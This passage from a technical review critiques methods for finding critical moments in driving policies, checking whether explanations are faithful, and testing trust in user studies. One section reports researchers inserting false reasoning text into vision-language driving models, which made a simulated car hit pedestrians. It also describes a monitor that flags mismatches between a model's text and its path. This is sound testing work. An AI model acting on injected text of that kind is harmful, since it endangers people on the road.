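where $d$ is the distribution of marked states, $\rho$ the usual distribution of starting states, and $\beta$ the share of marked ones. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when a quarter or half of the episodes began at marked states.

RICE also changes the reward, to encourage the policy to try something new:

$$R' = R + \lambda\,\lVert f(s') - \hat f(s')\rVert^2$$

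Here $s'$ is the next state, and $f$ is a network with fixed random parameters. The network $\hat f$ learns to copy the output of $f$ in the states the policy visits. It copies poorly in unfamiliar states, so the bonus is high there and shrinks as the policy revisits them. The weight $\lambda$ scales the bonus.

One of the eight main tasks was driving in the MetaDrive simulator. The table gives the reward after further training, with the standard deviation in brackets.

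| Further training | Where episodes start | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.30 (2.25) |
| Ordinary training | usual starts | 13.37 (3.10) |
| StateMask's repair method | marked states only | 7.62 (1.77) |
| RICE | random visited states and usual starts | 11.72 (1.77) |
| RICE | marked states and usual starts | 17.03 (1.65) |

StateMask's repair method and the full version of RICE used the same mask network, but StateMask's repair made the policy worse, while RICE gave the best result. Cheng and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, because a policy that practises only marked states can lose its skill elsewhere. They also note that a state can be critical even though the agent has already learned the best action there, in which case more practice hardly helps. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the network marked the wrong states.

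A successful repair is also weak evidence *for* the marks. Any policy may improve with more training, an exploration bonus or more varied starting points. If a developer reports only that the reward rose from 10.30 to 17.03, nobody can tell which of these caused the gain. To isolate the effect of the marks, the developer can compare them with random states, using the same number of training steps, the same bonus and the same share of restarts. RICE includes this comparison in the fourth row. Random states gave a reward of 11.72, 5.3 points less than marked states and even less than ordinary training. The 5.3-point difference is about three times the standard deviation of either result, so the choice of states probably mattered on this task.

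The advantage varies by task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, restarting from random states gave a reward of 3,649 and restarting from marked states gave 3,664, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The driving result is also a reward rather than a crash rate, so it may partly reflect faster progress. Random states are a weak baseline for driving because most of them are uneventful. Any rule that selects moments with other cars nearby might beat them, so a stricter experiment would also restart from states with a short time to collision.

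### How much of a repair comes from the marks

In *CounterPlay*'s retry experiments, a driving policy returns to an earlier state and tries another driving style. The results show how easily a repair can get too much credit. Wei and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulated steps. Returning to a point near the failure didn't help by itself, since a policy restarted eight decisions before each failure and trained as usual scored 58.5, slightly less than the 58.7 from ordinary further training.

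In another comparison, the policy learned to imitate an aggressive version of itself, without any search for failures or earlier states. It scored 65.4, close to the full method's 66.6, so most of the gain in score did not require marking any states. The targeted retries did reduce at-fault collisions, which occurred in 2.6% of runs, compared with 4.5% for the imitation of aggressive driving. The full method mainly repaired hesitation. It corrected 46% of the original policy's timeouts, compared with 5% for ordinary training, while the figures for at-fault collisions were much closer, at 39% and 30%, with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points.

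Wei and colleagues tested fixed restart points, which are a useful substitute for the random ones they didn't test. The best fixed restart point came within 1.4 points of the full method, so choosing when to restart seems to add much less than changing the driving style.

### Training against a limited number of disturbances

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, introduces CARRL, another method that concentrates training on critical moments. An adversary network finds these moments by disturbing what the car observes, at no more than five of up to 30 decisions in a drive. It earns a reward only when the car crashes, so it has to learn when a disturbance does the most harm. The car and the adversary take turns training.

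The adversary is rewarded for causing crashes rather than for lowering the policy's return, so the moments it learns to disturb should be safety-critical, not ones where a disturbance would only cause a late arrival or a rough ride. But it finds moments when a misperception is dangerous, and a policy can also crash by making a bad decision when its perception is correct.

The tests took place at one simulated junction, where the car turned left across traffic. The table compares collision rates for three strengths of disturbance. The right-hand column gives the lowest rate among six other training methods.

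| Disturbance | CARRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Weak | 3.67% | 31.83% |
| Medium | 4.40% | 50.50% |
| Strong | 38.67% | 61.33% |

The paper's headline claim is a reduction of at least 22.66%, which is the difference in percentage points in the last row. The differences are large, but only CARRL had trained against this kind of adversary.

The policy also controls only acceleration, so it can't steer around another car, and driving slowly is one of the few ways it can become safer. Without disturbances, CARRL averaged 11.0 m/s, while two other methods that also had no collisions averaged 12.6 and 13.0 m/s. Some of the gain may therefore come from general caution rather than better decisions at critical moments.

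The paper's closest comparison is with a version trained with disturbances at every step. CARRL outperformed it both without disturbances and with a few well-timed ones. When the testers disturbed every step, CARRL's collision rate was 26.8% lower, but its success rate was 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, like the headline figure, the share of drives that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. Wei and colleagues attribute the other version's weakness to a lack of undisturbed driving in its training, so the comparison changes the number of disturbances as well as their timing. To show that timing matters, they would have to train a car against five randomly timed disturbances.

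### Editing the policy only where it will fail

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original policy as it is and correct its output in selected states. They define these states with two sets:

- The **feasible set** $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ contains every state from which the original policy $\pi$ will drive safely for ever.
- The **recoverable set** $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ contains every state outside the feasible set from which other actions can bring the car back into it, safely and in finite time.

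A critical state can be either feasible or recoverable. If the car ahead brakes hard and the policy will respond in time, the state is critical but feasible, and nothing needs correcting. If the policy will respond too late but better actions could still prevent a crash, the state is recoverable. The recoverable set is therefore close to what an engineer wants from a search for mistakes, because it contains states where the policy will fail but the failure is still avoidable.

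It leaves out some states that a good driver could survive. Guan and Li illustrate this with a motorway with a slip road and a construction zone. A car on parts of the slip road could stay safe but couldn't get back to a position the original policy could handle.

The car from the previous section, 30 m behind a slower leader and closing at 10 m/s, shows how this affects timing. If its policy always holds the car's current speed, it will crash after three seconds, so it is already outside the feasible set at the start. If something slowed the car to the leader's speed, the policy would hold that speed and stay safe, so the first three decisions are all recoverable. XMind's backward search would pick the last of these decisions, when braking becomes urgent, whereas Guan and Li's method would correct the policy from the first.

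The edited policy is

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s),$$

where $\delta$ is a learned correction and $g$ is a gate. The gate is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set, where the car therefore drives exactly as before. To find the recoverable states and the best correction, Guan and Li use a score $G$ that satisfies

$$G(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is feasible} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ \beta \max_a G(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

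where $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. If the car needs ten steps to return to the feasible set and $\beta$ is 0.99, the score is about 0.90. The correction learns to choose actions that maximise $G$, which means returning as fast as possible. $G$ doesn't measure how narrow the escape is. In the example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs two decisions to match the leader's speed, whether it starts at once or two seconds later. Its score is 0.98 in both cases, although the later start leaves much less room.

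### The guarantee and the trained networks

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy never has an accident as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. The guarantee doesn't apply if, for example, another driver's sudden move puts the car outside both sets of states. The proof also assumes that both sets are known exactly, that the correction is the best possible one, and that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the current state and action fully determine the next state, including how all other road users move.

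In practice, neural networks estimate both sets. The feasibility network learns from simulated drives of limited length. All states before an accident count as infeasible, while all states in a drive that ends without one count as feasible, even if the car would have crashed a second later. The network receives the original model's internal encoding of the scene, so a hazard missing from the encoding can't open the gate. The gate opens when estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and it closes when estimated feasibility rises above 0.9. The proof doesn't cover these estimates and thresholds, so the trained system has to be judged by its test results.

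Guan and Li tested it on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. A scenario is unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area. They also used reinforcement learning to retrain the whole original network on the same unsafe training scenarios.

| Policy | Repaired, of 244 unsafe scenarios | Newly unsafe, of 1,464 safe scenarios | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 13 | 140 |
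| Fully retrained | 111 | 593 | 726 |

The reported 48% fall in safety incidents is based only on the 117 of 244 unsafe scenarios that were repaired. Another 13 scenarios became unsafe, so the net fall is from 244 to 140, or 43%.

The results also show a gap between the networks and the exact sets. The gate opened in 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, and at least 85 of those 202 stayed unsafe despite a correction. It also opened in 85 scenarios that the original policy had completed safely. If the simulation is otherwise repeatable, all 13 new failures came from these originally safe scenarios, so about one in seven unnecessary corrections led to an accident. In the theory, a correction from a recoverable state can't cause an accident.

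In one scenario, a car approached a red light while another vehicle pulled into its path from the side. The original policy slowed down and collided after 14.1 seconds. The edited policy made three corrections, each lasting less than a second, and sped up enough to get past. Guan and Li then removed the corrections one at a time. Without the first or the second, the car crashed. Without the third, it still got past, but the smallest gap shrank from 53 cm to 45 cm. This is direct evidence that two of the three marked moments mattered for this repair. However, the side vehicle followed its recorded path, and the safety measure doesn't count red-light violations, so speeding up may have been a worse choice than it appears.

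Removing a correction shows that it was needed, but not that correcting at other moments would have worked less well. Testing that would require applying the same corrections at random times, with the gate open for the same total time. This is a demanding comparison because the gate was open 39% of the time in the unsafe scenarios, so a random gate would also be open at many of the decisive moments.

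The fully retrained policy, which has no gate, repaired almost as many unsafe scenarios as the edited one, so the repairs alone are little evidence that the gate found the right states. The safe scenarios provide better evidence, because the edited policy caused 13 failures in them and the retrained policy caused 593. But the two policies were also trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the gate's effect. Running the same learned correction with the gate always open would show how much of the difference comes from choosing when to intervene.

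## Explaining why the car chose its action

A criticality score or a rollout can show that a choice mattered, but not why the policy made it. Suppose a car slows down in time when the car ahead brakes. It may have responded to the shrinking gap, the other car's brake lights, or a red traffic light further on. The recording looks the same in all three cases, but a car that responds only to brake lights will hit a braking car whose lights are broken.

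An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the car's action. People can find an explanation convincing even if it gives the wrong cause, so asking them whether it makes sense is not enough to test faithfulness. A tester has to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes.

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review that identifies five uses of explanation methods: interpretable design, interpretable surrogate models, interpretable monitoring, auxiliary explanations and interpretable validation. They expect explanations to help developers find faults and users calibrate their trust. Explanations must be faithful to serve either purpose, since a developer who trusts a wrong explanation will repair the wrong thing.

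### Heat maps over the camera image

A heat map colours each part of the camera image by its supposed influence on the car's action. One method uses the gradient $|\partial a/\partial x_i|$, which measures how sensitive the action $a$ is to a small change in pixel $x_i$. Many networks contain attention layers, which give each image region a weight and pass on a weighted sum, so an engineer can plot the weights directly. A slower method covers one region at a time and records how much the action changes.

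The gradient can be small at the pixels that caused the action. Suppose a policy's probability of braking is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is −3 at an empty crossing and 5 when a pedestrian is on it. The pedestrian raises the probability from 5% to 99%. The slope of $\sigma$ is only 0.007 at $z = 5$, compared with 0.045 at $z = -3$, so small changes to the pedestrian's pixels hardly affect the output, and the saliency map may be faint there. This happens when the policy is most certain, which may well be in an emergency.

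Attention weights have a different weakness, which is that later layers may ignore the information an attention layer passes on. Kim and Canny checked for this in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), using a network that predicted steering from camera images. They covered the highlighted regions and kept only those that changed the prediction when covered. Some highlighted regions had no real influence.

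Even a map that passes this test shows only what the policy responds to, which may be the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. But braking causes the light to come on, so the network can't use the light to determine when to start braking.

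A heat map centred on the dashboard light would expose that mistake, but other mistakes are harder to see. If the map highlights the car in front, the policy may be using that car's distance or its brake lights, and the map looks sensible either way.

Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, build their maps from the policy's internal features. An explanation method breaks the network's internal activity into concepts, such as pavement or oncoming cars, and locates each one in the image. Do and colleagues combine the maps of the most active concepts and measure how much of the result falls outside the regions relevant to driving:

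$$\Gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of the map inside relevant regions}}{\text{total weight of the map}}$$

If 70% of the map's weight is on lanes and nearby vehicles, $\Gamma$ is 0.3. A high value is a good reason to investigate, but a low value gives only weak reassurance. Because the relevant regions include lane boundaries, a policy whose map covers only lane markings would score 0 even as a pedestrian steps into the road.

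The maps also weight each concept by how active it is, but a very active concept may have little effect on the steering. An engineer could test a concept's effect by switching it off inside the network and checking whether the car steers differently.

Do and colleagues combine $\Gamma$ with the policy's uncertainty and the unsteadiness of its controls to pick out likely failures. Language models then diagnose each failure and design new scenes for retraining. Do and colleagues report that retraining on these scenes makes policies more robust than retraining on scenes generated in other ways. Better driving afterwards is only indirect evidence that the diagnosis was right, as it is with repairs that start from marked states.

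### Policies that people can read

A policy that is itself a small decision tree doesn't need a separate explanation. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trained such trees by reinforcement learning. At each branching point, the tree compares one observed number, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane, with a threshold. Each branch ends in a short formula that computes the steering or acceleration from a few of the observed numbers.

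Training is difficult because reinforcement learning adjusts a policy in small steps, and a yes-or-no test has no slope to follow. Earlier methods therefore trained a soft tree, in which each branching point outputs a probability of going left:

$$y = \sigma\big(\alpha(w\cdot x - b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of observed numbers, $w$ holds their weights, $b$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ controls how sharp the decision is. After training, the developer kept only the largest weight at each point and turned the probability into a yes or no.

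This conversion can reverse a decision. For $x = (2, 3)$, $w = (2, -1.5)$, $b = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the soft tree computes 4 − 4.5 − 1 = −1.5, so its probability of going left is 18%. The conversion removes the second weight, which changes the result to 4 − 1 = 3, and the converted tree always goes left.

Paleja and colleagues instead use the firm version for every action during training, and the soft version only to work out how to adjust the weights. People therefore read the same tree that earned the reward in training. The table shows the results for steering along a curving lane in one of Leurent's simulated environments.

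| Policy | Parameters | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 69,377 | 478 |
| Tree trained in its firm form, two numbers per formula | 125 | 459 |
| Tree trained to imitate the network | 46 | 395 |
| Soft tree before conversion | 226 | 465 |
| The same tree after conversion | 61 | −43,526 |

The last two rows show that a tree can be very unfaithful to the policy it is meant to explain. If a developer ran the soft tree in the car and showed people the converted one, those people would be reading a policy that can't stay in its lane. The tree that imitates the network does much better, but its lower reward shows that it doesn't always drive as the network does. We also can't tell from an average reward whether the two differ on easy stretches or at critical moments.

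Paleja and colleagues' main performance claim is that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33% on a multi-lane ring road. That figure compares the best tree with the average of three networks of different sizes. The best tree beats the best of the three networks by 3%.

Readable policies don't remove causal confusion, but they make it easier to spot. If a decision tree braked only when a brake light was on, a reader could see that test in the tree. However, these trees take measured quantities such as position and speed as input. A car with cameras would need another network to produce those numbers, and reading the tree wouldn't reveal why that network made a mistake.

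### Safety layers that explain their refusals

Another option is to leave the policy unreadable and explain a separate safety layer, called a shield. This program checks the policy's possible actions against a model of the world and blocks those that are too risky. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) represents a shield as a hierarchy of decision trees. A single tree would be too large to read, because a shield can allow several actions in the same state.

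Before the system runs, the method uses the world model to analyse the risk of each action in each state. A first tree then sorts states into four risk categories: safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. While the system runs, the method generates a small local tree that explains which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why it rules out the others. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield.

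Behind a braking leader, for example, such a local tree might show that only slowing down is allowed because the gap is too short for the closing speed. This is close to what an engineer wants to know about a safety-critical state, because it compares the available actions by their risk. ("Critical" is a level of risk here, so it need not match Huang and colleagues' definition, which compares action values.)

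But the tree explains why the shield blocked an action, not why the policy chose it. If a policy keeps trying to accelerate towards braking cars, the shield may prevent every crash without fixing the policy. The explanation also depends on the world model. If that model assumes the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the tree will give a clear but wrong reason for allowing a gap that is too short.

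### Reasons in words

Vision-language-action models are driving policies built on language models. They take in camera images, generate text about the scene and the planned manoeuvre, and output a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters, typically generates one sentence that names a manoeuvre and a reason for it. Its trajectory covers 6.4 seconds.

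The sentence may not fully explain the action, because the part of the model that computes the trajectory also uses the images directly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that in some designs the trajectory doesn't explicitly depend on the text, so the text may only justify the action afterwards. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. In their human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning was not consistently linked to better trajectories.

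The direct test is to replace the text and leave the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. Any new wording might shift the trajectory a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited},\text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased},\text{original}),$$

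where $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, $\Delta$ is 0.6 m. The table gives $\Delta$ for deleting the text and for rewriting its driving decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
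|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 (earlier version) | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning, but changing it had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so this figure doesn't mean that the text accounts for a fifth of each decision. The figure is also an average, which could combine many scenes where the text made no difference with a few where it completely changed the action.

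Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object named in the text. The models' new texts no longer treated the object as present, which suggests the texts do depend on the scene. But the new trajectory didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new text.

### Agreement is not enough

Checking whether the text and the trajectory agree is easier, but agreement is weaker evidence. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the same rate as a coin toss. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset.

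The figure for Alpamayo may be too pessimistic. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, describe a case where the model planned to "nudge left" on a road that bends right. The planned path moved the car from the right of the lane's centre to the left, but ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the path's end point. If they measured that position from the car's initial heading, bends could account for some of the apparent contradictions.

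High agreement between a model's explanations and its actions can also mislead. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the driving model ORION in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench*, and found that its text and actions agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. They then inserted text that had accompanied braking throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 m. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's text and actions probably agreed because both depended on the same images.

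Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, text about a nonexistent pedestrian made the car travel 15 m less in 5.9 seconds, and text about a nonexistent car made it travel 20 m less. The earlier Alpamayo-R1 responded a third to a fifth as strongly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer version's extra reinforcement learning, which was meant to align its actions with its text.

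*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for the same model. Replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text with rationales for incompatible manoeuvres didn't change its trajectory, but this was tested on only one scene. Nguyen and colleagues ran far more trials, but they used simulated images from CARLA. Alpamayo had learned from real images, so it may have understood the simulated ones less well and relied more on the text. The text's influence probably varies from scene to scene, so an average can't show whether it matters in an emergency.

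Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the models' trajectory error and how often they correctly answered questions about causes in a scene. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

### Correcting the text during a drive

If the text does influence the car, correcting it might prevent crashes. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this on Alpamayo 1.5 without changing the driving model. They trained a second network, called TRUST, to estimate from the images and the first few words whether the finished text will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words):

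$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\,e^{\beta(g(w)-\bar g)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the original probability of token $w$, $g(w)$ is the predicted log-odds of a correct text if $w$ comes next, and $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the ten tokens. With $\beta = 15$, the value used for driving, if two tokens are equally likely at first and one has a $g$ that is 0.1 higher, that token becomes about 4.5 times as likely as the other.

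Karnik and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose AI model, to judge whether the texts were correct. They gave it the same camera images as the driving model, and a text counted as correct only if the images supported its claims and the proposed action suited the scene. They excluded cases it labelled unclear. On 730 texts from new scenes, the share judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter on a sample of 100 scenes, but the share it judged correct also rose, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

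Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 simulated drives with and without the corrections. They also looked separately at 300 hard drives, in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path. They report collision rates, which correspond to these numbers of drives with a collision:

| Drives | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 144 | 136 |
| 300 hard drives | 46 | 32 |
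| Other 588 drives | 98 | 104 |

The 30% fall on the hard drives was statistically significant, but the change over all 888 was not. The last row, calculated by subtraction, shows slightly more collisions with the corrections. The uncorrected car crashed in 15% of the hard drives and 17% of the others, so straying from the recorded path is a poor predictor of crashes.

These 300 drives were chosen because they went badly, so a second attempt could also have gone better by chance. But a rival method, which generated four complete texts and used the one that TRUST rated highest, left their collision rate unchanged. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in collision rate.

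The experiment is good evidence that the text influences this model's driving, because only the text differed. It is weaker evidence that better reasons prevented the crashes. On the hard drives, the number of texts that called for braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. The corrections may have helped partly by making the car more cautious in general. Inserting the same number of braking texts at random moments would test this.

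The benefit also depends on the model. When Karnik and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm, the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69% to 90%, but the arm's success rate stayed at about 78%.

### Tests where the choice decides the outcome

Most of these experiments average over ordinary driving. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5 in situations where a wrong action would cause a crash. They placed an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. When the model generated its own text, the car stopped every time.

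| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 0 of 4 |

Both pedestrian scenes were therefore safety-critical. The text determined the outcome when the obstacle was small in the image, but had no effect when a car filled the lane. Four trials per row are too few for a reliable rate, and the unfamiliar simulator may have exaggerated the effect. Even so, the result shows that faithfulness is risky, because a false sentence can make a car that acts on its text hit someone.

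Yu and colleagues looked for unsafe trajectories by checking whether each one matched the model's text. They collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and first checked the texts by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images didn't support. Only 16 of the 42 texts about lane changes were reliable. In 26 of the 100 outputs with reliable texts, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

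A mismatch between the text and the trajectory is therefore a useful warning, but checking for one misses plans in which both are wrong. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, all with reliable texts, five trajectories matched their text. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor that compares the text with the car's path relative to its lane. It flagged between seven and ten of the 15 unsafe plans, depending on which AI model judged the match. With the most accurate of those models, it also wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 safe plans in the main set.

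A few small tests have examined stated reasoning at safety-critical states, but the evidence for the other kinds of explanation is less direct. Although shield explanations focus on risky states by design, smaller trees don't show that the world model is right about those states. Paleja and colleagues tested lane-keeping without other traffic, and covering parts of an image in ordinary recordings shows little about emergencies. Engineers could get better test cases from rollouts by picking moments where one action leads to a crash and another avoids it. They could then remove the object or change the sentence that the explanation names, and check whether the car changes its action.

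## User studies: whether people trust the right policy

Marked moments and explanations help passengers only if they lead to better decisions about the car. Researchers have tested this by asking people how much they trust a policy, when they would take control from it, which of two policies is better, and what a policy will do or is trying to achieve. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who has seen ten examples of a car braking well may trust it more but fail to take control at a junction it can't handle.

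### Planted errors in a game of Pong

Huang and colleagues ran two studies in 2018. In the first, they tested how people react when a policy's critical states reveal a mistake. They used Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball, because its critical states are easy to recognise. The paddle's movement matters when the ball has almost reached it, but hardly matters while the ball is flying towards the opponent.

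Seventy-two people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They first looked at six game situations and agreed that two were critical. They then learned about a policy and said, for each of the six situations, whether they would take control from it.

Six groups learned different things about the policy. One group read only that it wins 95% of the time. The others each saw a small set of critical states, which Huang and colleagues had built by hand so that each set contained at most one error. One set was correct, and one lacked a critical state. Two included a state that wasn't really critical, with the error mild in one set and clear in the other. In the last set, the policy made the wrong move in a critical state.

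Participants who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing or extra critical states didn't significantly change any of the three ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

The groups were also small, at about 12 people each. If 6 of 12 people took control in one group and 10 of 12 in another, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. People showed a weak tendency to take control more often after a missing or extra state (p = 0.11), so some may have noticed these errors. It would be useful to know how many, because viewers of a driving policy's critical states would also have to notice omissions, such as missing red lights.

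Almost half of the participants who had seen only correct behaviour still chose to take control in a critical situation. Huang and colleagues regard this as unnecessary, since the policy had acted correctly in a similar state. In a car, however, it could be a sensible choice. If the policy fails with probability $p$, a crash costs $C$ and a takeover costs $c$, a driver who would certainly avoid the crash should take over when

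$$pC > c.$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a takeover, a user should take over whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1%. Seeing the policy act correctly once can't rule out such a small risk. The participants also faced no penalty for taking over, so they had little reason to leave the policy in control.

### Two policies on a highway

For the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies in a simulator that shows a highway from above. The car can only steer and must get past slower vehicles. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for only 3,000. They wanted to find out whether critical states help people see that A is better.

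Sixty people from Mechanical Turk, split into three groups of 20, all judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, one from each cluster of similar high-scoring states. Another group watched each policy drive for a minute, and the third saw how each policy acted in random states. Participants then rated their trust and said, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of which were critical.

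People who had seen critical states rated policy A better than policy B on all five trust questions. This trend was less consistent after the one-minute drives and absent after the random states. But the difference in reported trust wasn't statistically significant, even in the critical-states group. The only significant difference in that group's ratings was that people agreed more with policy A's choice of critical states (p = 0.01). Policy B's set included at least two states that Huang and colleagues considered false alarms.

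The answers about taking control showed a clearer difference. The critical-states group was significantly more likely to take control from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001), while neither of the other groups was.

That p-value may be too small. Sixty people rated two policies in seven critical situations, giving 840 answers, and the test of whether the policies' effect differed between groups has 777 degrees of freedom. This fits an analysis that allows for each person's general readiness to take control but otherwise treats the answers as independent. The answers probably weren't independent, because someone who disliked policy B would have given it higher takeover ratings in all seven situations. Averaging each person's answers for each policy before the analysis would avoid this problem.

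### Whether policy A was really better

Policy A crashed once per 700 time steps on average, and policy B once per 640. Over 10,000 steps, that is about 14 crashes for A and 16 for B. If crashes are independent, a tester would need to run each policy for roughly 670,000 steps for a difference this small to reach twice its standard error. A participant who thought the two policies were equally likely to crash was therefore nearly right.

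Huang and colleagues call policy A better because it had learned to handle a few simple traffic scenes in which policy B failed, including two of the seven critical test situations. They also point out that the car often ends up where it can't avoid a crash, since it can't brake and the other traffic is slower. Such crashes could hide a real difference between the policies. If 12 of each policy's crashes per 10,000 steps were unavoidable, policy A would cause two avoidable crashes and policy B four. Replaying each crash with different steering would show how many were avoidable, but the paper gives only the overall crash rates.

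The main test also combines all seven critical situations. Ideally, a passenger would take control from policy B only in the situations it can't handle. But a passenger who decided that policy B was the worse driver and took control a little more often everywhere could produce the same combined result. Comparing the situations policy B can handle with those it can't would show whether people had learned *when* to distrust it.

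### Fewer takeovers from both policies

People who had seen critical states were less likely to take control from either policy than people in the other two groups. Huang and colleagues see this as a gain in trust, in addition to people's better ability to tell the policies apart. Fewer takeovers may well be an improvement with policy A, but they could be dangerous with policy B, because the critical test situations included scenes in which it fails.

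Suppose each policy gets into 100 critical situations. People who have seen random states take control from each policy 80 times. People who have seen critical states take control from policy A 50 times and from policy B 65 times. The second group distinguishes the policies better, but leaves policy B in control 35 times instead of 20. If policy B fails in most of those situations, seeing its critical states has made its passengers less safe.

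The way the examples were chosen could contribute to this effect. The scores come from the policy's own estimates, so the ten examples may mostly show states the policy has learned to handle, and people get a good impression of a policy when they see it react competently ten times in a row.

### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir (2018) asked people to choose between agents that played Pacman. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, scores each state by the gap between the best and worst action values and keeps the highest-scoring states from 50 simulated games. A single frame is hard to interpret, so the algorithm shows each state in a 40-step clip, with most of the steps leading up to that state. Each summary contains five clips.

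The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw random clips, clips from the start of an agent's play, and summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

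The opening clips misled people most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants' comments suggest that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, and that people mistook this for poor play. A passenger who judges a car by the first few minutes of a ride could make a similar mistake.

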